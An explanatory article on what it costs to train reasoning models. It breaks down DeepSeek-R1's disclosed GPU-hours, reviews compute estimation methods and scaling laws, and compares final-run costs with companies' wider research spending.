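# What it costs to train a reasoning model, and how that compares with scaling trends

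## What reasoning training is and where its costs arise

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers make one by further training an ordinary language model, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and the training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. "Reasoning" is a label for this style of output, and Raschka (2026) cautions in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* against taking it to mean that the model reasons the way people do.

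OpenAI popularized reasoning training with o1, which it released in September 2024 with few details of how it was trained. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, a model of about the same strength on benchmarks, along with its weights and a description of the recipe, and sold access at roughly a thirtieth of o1's price. Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real training costs. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined the disclosed details that month and found the accusation implausible, and a later version of DeepSeek's own paper put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay, which Epoch AI later quoted, that every company was still spending little on this stage and that all were working to raise it to "hundreds of millions and billions". By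 July 2026 Raschka described reasoning models as a standard part of new releases, so the question of cost now applies to most new models.

### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because its "mixture of experts" design routes each token through a few specialized blocks. Compute estimates are therefore based on the 37 billion active parameters.

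Pre-training is the first stage and usually the largest. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large text collection, which for V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. This text includes worked solutions, but the resulting base model has no particular tendency to work through a problem step by step.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate worked examples, which can be written by people or by a stronger model. When a stronger model writes them, the procedure is called distillation and the stronger model is called the teacher.

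Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems and a checker, but no worked solutions. The model produces its own attempts. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code against unit tests, and returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The program does not score the intermediate steps. Raschka notes that DeepSeek tried using intermediate steps in training and found that it did not help.

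In practice, training recipes mix these stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. R1, the released product, had four stages of training after the base model: fine-tuning on a few thousand cleaned-up examples, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 further examples, and a second, shorter round of reinforcement learning. "The cost of the reinforcement learning" can therefore refer to one run or several, and an earlier run produced some of the fine-tuning data.

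### The reinforcement learning loop

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a year earlier. One pass through the loop with R1-Zero's settings goes as follows.

The model receives 32 questions and writes 16 separate attempts at each, which makes 512 rollouts. (In practice DeepSeek generated 8,192 at a time and split them into 16 such batches.) The checker scores every rollout. Within each group of 16, the algorithm then turns the reward r of each rollout into an "advantage":

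A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the advantages. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the training objective caps how much a single update can gain from changing the probabilities, and it penalizes drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then writes the next batch. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, during which its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

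GRPO uses the group mean to save money. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO drops this network and compares each attempt with the others at the same question. This saves compute and tuning effort more than it improves quality. When DeepSeek compared the two on a smaller model, a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO. However, GRPO's comparison only works with many attempts per question, and Shao and colleagues used 64.

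If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, though the group has used its full share of chip time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) call such groups degenerate in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, and a good part of the literature they survey consists of ways to avoid spending chip time on them.

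Costs also rise during a run. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as training went on, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after which both length and accuracy jumped. Multiplying the number of steps by the initial answer length therefore underestimates the total.

### FLOP, GPU-hours and utilization

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the total number of them that a training run performs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that almost every estimate still uses. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again.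 With N parameters and D tokens:

- training costs about 6 × N × D FLOP;
- generating text costs about 2 × N FLOP per token.

Pre-training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer with that model takes 2 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^12 FLOP, sixty million times less.

Developers rent or buy chips, not FLOP, so cost reports often use GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour, whether or not the work keeps it busy. Utilization is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the workload achieves, and it links the two units:

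FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Nvidia's H100 has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so it delivers about 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilization. At that rate, one H100 would finish the small model's pre-training in about 300,000 seconds, or 83 hours, which would cost about $170 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

Erdil's check on DeepSeek-V3 applies the same calculation to a full-size model. The 6-FLOP rule gives 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's disclosed training speed implies 2.66 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.3 million at $2 per hour. Dividing the FLOP total by what the chips could have done at peak in that time gives a utilization of about 23%. This is unspectacular but plausible for a mixture-of-experts model, which is a large part of why Erdil trusted DeepSeek's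 numbers. Epoch AI puts the H100's peak at about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so a utilization figure is hard to interpret without knowing which precision it assumes.

The rule also ignores the compute used to process earlier text through attention, which grows with the length of that text. Kaplan and colleagues could leave it out because their models mostly processed 1,024 tokens at a time, but reasoning models generate far more. For DeepSeek-V3, whose attention mechanism requires unusually large amounts of arithmetic, Erdil estimated that generation at an average length of 4,000 tokens takes about 4 FLOP per active parameter per token, rather than 2.

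### Why writing the rollouts takes most of the time

Generating a rollout token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Generation therefore accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic but a much larger share of the running time.

Generating rollouts is slow because a model must write its tokens one after another. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. When the model trains on a finished text, it can process all the tokens in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units far busier. Rollouts also differ in length, and in the simplest set-up the update cannot start until the longest one is done. In the training runs that *History Rhymes* (2025) examines, the chip that finished first in one step sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. Developers also cannot simply generate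 rollouts once and keep reusing them, as they do with pre-training text, because each update changes the model whose attempts they want to score.

The small model shows how much a step's share of the arithmetic can differ from its share of the time. Suppose it generates 512 rollouts of 4,000 tokens each, about 2 million tokens in all. Generation takes 4 × 10^15 FLOP and the update takes 1.2 × 10^16. If we assume, for illustration, that the same chip reaches 40% utilization during the update but only 5% during generation, the update takes about 31 seconds and generation about 82. Generation then accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but nearly three quarters of the time.

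The measured share of reinforcement learning time spent on generation varies a good deal, mostly with the length of the answers. *History Rhymes* reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) puts the share at half or more for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters on four older chips. Both papers propose ways to make rollouts more efficient, which creates some incentive to show the problem at its worst. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%, but their own test found 49% on ordinary production-style requests and 58% on a version with longer chains of thought. Generation seems to take the largest share of time in a typical run, and almost the entire run when answers are very long.

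Applying a pre-training utilization of 30 or 40% to the GPU-hours of a reinforcement learning run will probably overestimate the FLOP used. Using the same utilization to convert a FLOP estimate into dollars will probably underestimate the cost.

### The pre-training scaling laws

The relation between spending and results in pre-training was well studied long before reasoning models appeared. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. They found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, and that these trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. The returns are steady but small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11% if the compute is used efficiently.

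They also concluded that, as the compute budget grows, most of it should go into larger models: the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In their fits, loss falls faster with data than with parameters, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the preference for larger models by noting that, under the 6ND rule, extra tokens use up compute just as extra parameters do, and that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The advice shaped a generation of models, including GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

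Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned Kaplan and colleagues' rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the small size of many of Kaplan and colleagues' models, but mainly to the use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which updates shrink over a run) for all training lengths, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. To test the new rule, they used the same compute budget as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests and needed less compute to run. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual reference point.

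They summed up their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. Both penalties shrink ever more slowly as N and D grow. For a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the lowest loss is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). In practice, the fitted values of α and β are nearly equal, so the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes with budget (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, 2025).

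*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula fits Hoffmann's own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. The formula also has no term for reinforcement learning, whose returns need a separate curve, and it predicts loss rather than the share of problems a model solves.

### Questions to ask of a cost report

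Adding V3's pre-training to the $294,000 for R1's reasoning training multiplies the bill by about nineteen, and both totals are honest answers to the question of what R1 cost. Before comparing any two figures, a reader needs to know:

- Which stages does the figure cover? It may include pre-training, fine-tuning and every round of reinforcement learning, or only the last of these.
- Does it stop at the final training run, meaning the run or runs that directly produced the released model? Erdil's estimates leave out experiments, salaries and overhead, and Epoch AI has pointed out that trying out different problems and rewards might cost far more than the main run.
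- Is it in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars, and what utilization, precision and hourly price connect them?
- How many questions, rollouts per question and tokens per rollout did the training use? With these an outsider can redo the sum.
- What did the developer get from others? A free base model, a teacher's outputs and a ready-made set of problems with answers all cost somebody something.
- How much human work went into writing examples, choosing problems and checking results?
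- What can the finished model do, and how many tokens does it write to do it? A model that was cheap to train can still be expensive each time it answers.

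## Working out what a reported cost covers

DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 is easy to break down because the company published the GPU-hours behind it. The figure came out on 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), with a supplement on training costs. The January preprint contained no such estimate, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. The low cost that rattled technology stocks that January must therefore have been the $5.6 million DeepSeek had already reported for V3, the base model.

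### The R1 cost table

The supplement, which also forms part of the later preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, divides the cost as follows:

| | R1-Zero | Creating fine-tuning data | R1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 GPU-hours | 101,000 | 5,000 | 41,000 | 147,000 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $202,000 | $10,000 | $82,000 | $294,000 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with the same peak arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. DeepSeek calculated the dollar figures in the second row by multiplying the GPU-hours in the first by an assumed rental price, so they are not amounts that anybody paid. At $1.50 per GPU-hour the same work would cost about $220,000, and at $3 about $441,000.

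DeepSeek gives the size of the cluster as "64*8" H800s, which it used for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Some press reports give the number of chips as 648, but the table shows that this must be a misreading, probably because the asterisk got lost in copying. With 512 chips, 198 hours come to 101,376 GPU-hours and 80 hours come to 40,960, which match the two entries in the table. With 648 chips, the first run alone would have taken about 128,000 GPU-hours. CTV News and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* give the correct number.

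A subtler mistake is to pair the 80 hours with the $294,000, as CTV News comes close to doing. The 80 hours belong only to the R1 column, so dividing the full $294,000 by 512 chips and 80 hours gives about $7.20 per GPU-hour, three and a half times the price DeepSeek assumed. More than two thirds of the money went to R1-Zero. Counting that run is reasonable because the R1 recipe grew out of it, but a team that copied the finished recipe might spend closer to $92,000, the total of the other two columns.

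The table includes the cost of creating the fine-tuning data but doesn't show where the cost of the fine-tuning itself is counted. It may be in the R1 column, and it is small either way. The roughly 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. At the speed of V3's pre-training, this would take 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours and cost less than $5,000.

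The reported costs have no entry for some other work. DeepSeek trained two reward models, which score answers that no simple program can check, and fine-tuned six smaller models on R1's data. It ran the R1-Zero recipe on a separate 32-billion-parameter model. Before the main runs, it did preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s, the chip generation before the H100. DeepSeek says the results gave it the confidence to scale up, but it doesn't report the GPU hours or the price.

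### Adding the base model

A broader count includes the cost of training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 H800 GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for a further stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned the base model into a chat assistant. The total is 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at the same assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Adding R1's $294,000 brings it to $5.87 million, twenty times the figure in the headlines. R1 was trained from the base model, so V3's post-training could be left out, but that removes only $10,000. Several news reports did separate R1's cost from the base model's. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a *Nature* news story, reported that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the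 base model.

V3's reported GPU-hours also pass a second check besides Erdil's. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general scaling formulas to a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, against the 2.8 million reported. Its predicted cost of $2.9 million was much further from the reported $5.6 million. Most of that gap comes from the hourly price, which is about $1.16 in the prediction and $2 in the report. GPU-hours are therefore a better unit than dollars for comparing training runs on similar chips.

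V3's numbers have also been misreported, even during fact-checking. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on automatic fact-checking of AI-written research reports, discusses the statement that V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours. The automatic checker rightly rejected this as a thousandfold error, which a human annotator had let through. (On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, 2,788 million GPU-hours would have taken about 155 years.) But the checker also wrongly described the $5.6 million as an outside estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper. The paper gives that figure next to the hours and the assumed price, but the final human verdict left the checker's mistake uncorrected.

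Whether $5.6 million was surprisingly little for a model as good as V3 is a separate question from what the figure covers, and it depends on the long-run trend in training costs.

### Experiments, failed runs and data from other models

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change one component at a time to measure its effect. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what these cost. The best-known guess comes from *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, which Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), wrote for Interconnects soon after V3's release. He reasoned that DeepSeek, like other laboratories, would have tested its ideas in thousands of small runs before committing to a large one, and that the pre-training experiments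 probably used two to four times the compute in the report. That would add $11 million to $22 million and bring the total for V3 and R1 to between $17 million and $28 million.

Lambert was extrapolating from common practice, without inside knowledge of DeepSeek, but developers who disclose their experiments report roughly similar proportions. *DeepLoop* (2026), an academic paper on a new model design, reports about 3,700 GPU-hours for its published results and another 7,000 for experiments left out of the paper, so the whole project took nearly three times the GPU-hours of the published results. Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe for its Tülu 3 models, according to Lambert, but a conventional cost report would count only one of them.

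Post-training may need more of this trial and error than its small final runs suggest. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another Ai2 model family, explains that post-training, and reinforcement learning in particular, has a less developed theory than pre-training, so the team had to find good settings by running several experiments for each base model. To choose a learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, it ran four candidates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the whole R1 column in DeepSeek's table, and three quarters of it went to the rejected candidates. DeepSeek must have made similar choices for R1, but no published estimate covers them, and Lambert's multiple is for V3's pre-training only. The Olmo 3 team found the usual single dollar figure unrepresentative, so it reported elapsed time instead, including days lost to an unstable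 cluster.

The cost of data written by other models is harder to account for. The table lists 5,000 GPU-hours for R1's own fine-tuning data, but V3 also learned from synthetic data written by an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model, R1-Lite, and neither cost table includes that model's training. Media reports also said that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI would have borne part of the real cost. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that V3's web text would have contained some AI-written material. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without OpenAI's data.

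### Staff and hardware

Buying the chips used to train V3 would cost far more than renting them for the training run. Lambert takes $30,000 as the market price of an H100. At that price, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would cost about $61 million, eleven times the $5.6 million in DeepSeek's table. Charging the whole purchase to V3 would overstate its cost, because training occupied the chips for only about 57 days and they were then free for other work. But to train V3 this way for $5.6 million, a company would have needed either $61 million to buy the chips or a cloud provider willing to rent out that many at once.

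Estimates of all the hardware DeepSeek owned or rented are much larger. Lambert cites an estimate of 20,000 A100-equivalents from the newsletter ChinaTalk and one of 50,000 from Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Lambert concluded from such numbers that the chips had probably cost over $1 billion, at least if they were H100s, and that DeepSeek's compute cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The V3 paper names 139 technical authors, and he estimated their combined pay at more than $10 million a year. In total, he thought running DeepSeek cost close to $500 million a year.

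These estimates are much less reliable than the cost tables, partly because their units are inconsistent. An H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100, so 20,000 to 50,000 A100-equivalents would be only about 6,000 to 16,000 H100s, worth between $190 million and $470 million at Lambert's price. A bill of over $1 billion requires more than 33,000 H100s, so either the counts referred to H100-class chips or the bill is too high.

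The kind of chip is in dispute too. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s despite American export controls, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Lambert noted that he did not know whether DeepSeek owned its chips or rented them. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek later acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, but it did not say how many.

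We could infer little about what R1 cost from even a perfect inventory of its developer's chips, because a company also uses its chips to serve customers and train other models, and they last for years. The inventory shows what resources a developer needed to have before it could attempt a $294,000 run.

### How much research spending goes into final runs

Company accounts offer a firmer basis than guesses about experiments. In January 2026 two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their listing documents disclosed what they had spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these totals with the estimated cost of the models that the companies released. They set the results beside an earlier estimate for OpenAI by Epoch AI, where their study also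 appeared:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (estimate) | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

The companies spent the remainder on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. Final runs here include pre-training and post-training. When a company released a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, Denain and Wu counted the base model's training only once.

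The cost estimate for the final runs starts with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training FLOP, converted into GPU-hours and then dollars. It assumes 15–35% utilization for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Because companies pay for a model's development some time before its release, the estimate matches each spending period with models released one quarter later. Repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different values drawn from the assumed ranges showed how much the result varied.

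For the two Chinese companies, the total comes from accounts, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate, so the final runs' share of the total depends heavily on the assumptions. Doubling the assumed hourly price or halving the assumed utilization doubles that share. Going from the least to the most expensive end of both ranges multiplies it by almost five. Denain and Wu assume a lower utilization for reinforcement learning, but they give it as 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. With the appendix's range, the same reinforcement learning FLOP would cost at least twice as much.

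MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video-generation model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax had not disclosed enough to determine the model's training compute precisely, and Denain and Wu estimated a median cost of $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They considered this plausible because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. The top of the interval exceeds the $32 million that MiniMax's 22.6% share of spending represents. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is a lower bound because it removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but leaves the research behind Hailuo in the denominator.

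Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside compute providers, so its true research spending may be higher and the final run's share lower. The table measures all three shares in money. The final runs would probably take a larger share if measured in FLOP, because experiments keep chips less busy than a well-prepared final run does.

It seems solid that final runs are a minority of research compute, since even the top of the interval without Hailuo is below a quarter. The ranking of the companies is much less certain. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

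If DeepSeek resembled these companies, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would correspond to between $26 million and $61 million of research compute. Lambert's multiple gives $17 million to $28 million. The ranges barely overlap, but the company-wide ratios should give higher figures because they also include research on unrelated projects.

### What the 2026 filings add

Anthropic filed for its own listing on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, and reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracted the $2.38 billion Anthropic spent on serving customers and an upper estimate of $640 million for free use of its models, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and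 Anthropic's own use of Claude. The filing describes compute as one shared resource and does not break down this remainder, so its figures cannot be added to the table above as a fourth row.

Figures for a company's total compute spending go out of date quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. Most of that growth is in spending that a cost report on an individual model would not include.

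OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, so its documents are not public. A leaked audited statement for 2025 gives total costs of $34 billion, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats as reported rather than filed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Neither figure separates final runs from experiments. Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown* covers only Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai because data is limited, so it leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer of reasoning models. For DeepSeek, the two cost tables remain the best evidence.

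### The comparison with OpenAI's $100 million

News reports on the *Nature* paper often compare the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. By that comparison, DeepSeek's training would appear more than 340 times cheaper.

But Altman was talking about building foundation models, and he said it more than a year before OpenAI released o1. The $294,000 excludes the cost of the foundation model. The nearest DeepSeek equivalent to his figure is V3's $5.576 million, which reduces the gap to a factor of at least about 18. Altman also didn't say whether his figure included experiments. If it did, the comparable DeepSeek figure would be the $17 million to $28 million estimated above, and the gap would shrink to at least roughly four- to sixfold. The remaining gap still combines differences in efficiency,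 two years of progress in chips and methods, and the price OpenAI paid per GPU-hour. OpenAI has never published the breakdown needed to separate them.

Comparisons that start from V3 are only slightly better matched. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which implies that they cost about $280 million each. Scientific American puts the cost of rival models at "tens of millions". The Decoder mentions estimates of tens to several hundred million dollars for V3 itself, far above DeepSeek's own total. Estimates that far apart cannot all be for a final training run at rental prices, and the higher ones for V3 make sense only if they include research or hardware purchases.

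### A checklist of cost boundaries

Reported costs are comparable only if the last line below that they include is the same. The multiples are for R1 and will differ for other models.

| Boundary | DeepSeek-R1 | Multiple of the line above | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training of the released model | $82,000 | | Disclosed GPU-hours, assumed price |
| Plus precursor model and fine-tuning data | $294,000 | 3.6 | Disclosed GPU-hours, assumed price |
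| Plus base model | $5.87 million | 20 | Disclosed GPU-hours, assumed price |
| Plus experiments and failed runs | $17–28 million | 3–5 | Interconnects' estimate, for V3's pre-training only |
| One year of the whole company, including staff | about $500 million | 18–30 | Interconnects' estimate, includes unrelated work |
| Purchase of all the company's chips | $0.2 billion to over $1 billion | none, since the chips last for years | Outside estimates, disputed |

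## Estimating reinforcement learning compute from a technical report

The first lines of that checklist are based on GPU-hours that DeepSeek disclosed eight months after it released R1. Until then, outsiders had to estimate the compute from the training settings, and they still do for many other models. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) describes the two standard methods. One counts the arithmetic operations that training requires, and the other multiplies the time the chips ran by their peak speed and utilization. Both work for reinforcement learning, with some changes.

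### Counting tokens

For a reinforcement learning run, the count is:

FLOP = steps × questions per step × rollouts per question × tokens per rollout × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

A step here means one update of the model. Technical reports often list the first three inputs among the training settings. The average rollout length is harder to find because developers tend to publish only the maximum length or a plot of the average over time.

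In the simplest case, the last input is 8 FLOP per parameter per token, with 2 for generating the token and 6 for training on it. DeepSeek also passes every rollout through a reference copy of the model to penalize drift from it, which adds about 2. Attention adds more when answers are long. These additions might raise the total by half, whereas a wrong guess about the number of rollouts can change it by a factor of a hundred, as happened with R1.

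### Starting from GPU-hours

The other method uses the conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP given earlier. Epoch AI illustrates it with ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Training the iGPT-L version took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. The V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed utilization of 30%, the training compute is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

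Utilization is the least certain input to the estimate because developers often don't report it. Sevilla and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs. These are reasonable defaults for pre-training but much too high for reinforcement learning. If a developer discloses both its GPU-hours and enough settings to count tokens, we can calculate utilization instead of assuming it.

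### The January 2025 estimate for R1-Zero

Erdil's estimate for Epoch AI is a good example of token counting because he set out every input. DeepSeek's January preprint showed about 8,000 update steps, and he read an average length of about 4,000 tokens off a plot. It did not state the number of questions per step or rollouts per question. He took those from DeepSeek's earlier work, which had used 1,024 questions and 64 rollouts of each. The rest is multiplication:

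- 8,000 × 1,024 × 64 = 524 million rollouts;
- 524 million × 4,000 = about 2.1 trillion tokens;
- 2.1 trillion × 37 billion active parameters × 8 = about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Erdil reached the 8 slightly differently. He allowed 4 FLOP for generation, because DeepSeek's attention mechanism takes a lot of compute, and 4 for the backward pass, with no separate forward pass during training. To estimate the cost, he assumed that the chips ran at 23% of their 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, as in V3's pre-training. That gives about 490,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $1 million at $2 per hour.

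He also checked the result against DeepSeek's prices. At the $1.10 per million tokens that DeepSeek originally charged for V3's output, 2 trillion tokens would have sold for $2.2 million, and at a later discounted price, for about $600,000. His $1 million estimate falls between these figures, but the check used the same 2 trillion tokens as the estimate, so it could only test the conversion into dollars.

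Erdil called the number of questions and rollouts per step the biggest source of uncertainty in his calculation. He thought 512 questions per step was quite plausible, and using that figure would have halved his estimate.

### Redoing the estimate with the real settings

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* supplies the missing settings:

| Input | January 2025 estimate | Revised paper | Estimate divided by real value |
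|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.77 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Rollouts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 |
| Tokens, at 4,000 per rollout | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion | 98 |
| FLOP, at 8 per parameter per token | 6.2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 98 |

Erdil overestimated the batch size by a factor of 128, assuming 65,536 rollouts per step when there were 512. The full run had more steps than Erdil assumed, which offset a little of this error and left the total about 98 times too high.

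The average answer length is uncertain because DeepSeek plots it without stating a number. An average of 4,000 tokens is probably too low for the whole run, since answers grew sharply after DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. If they averaged 4,000 tokens before that point and 16,000 afterwards, the average for the run would be about 6,500 tokens and the total compute about 10^22 FLOP. Even if every rollout had run to its maximum length, the model would have written about 210 billion tokens, a tenth of what Erdil assumed, so no assumption about length can support the January figure.

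In the revised settings, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used each set for 16 training steps of 512 rollouts. The 10,400 steps therefore took 650 rounds of generation, or about 5.3 million rollouts (650 × 8,192, which equals 10,400 × 512). Multiplying 8,192 by 10,400 is an easy mistake that overstates the compute sixteenfold.

Counting the questions helps to rule out that misreading. At 32 per step, R1-Zero worked through about 333,000 questions. *DeepSeek-R1* lists roughly 80,000 mathematics, coding, science and logic questions for reinforcement learning, so the model would have seen each about four times. With sixteen times as many questions per step, it would have seen each about 67 times. DeepSeek states that the run covered the data 1.6 times, which matches neither number but is much closer to four. The training set may have been larger than the published list.

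### The implied utilization

Guo and colleagues report 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 101,000 × 3,600 × 10^15, or about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, in that time. The corrected estimate of 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP is about 1.7% of that peak. If the average answer was 8,000 tokens long, utilization was about 3.5%. DeepSeek does not say which precision it used for this run, and both percentages would be lower if measured against the 8-bit peak.

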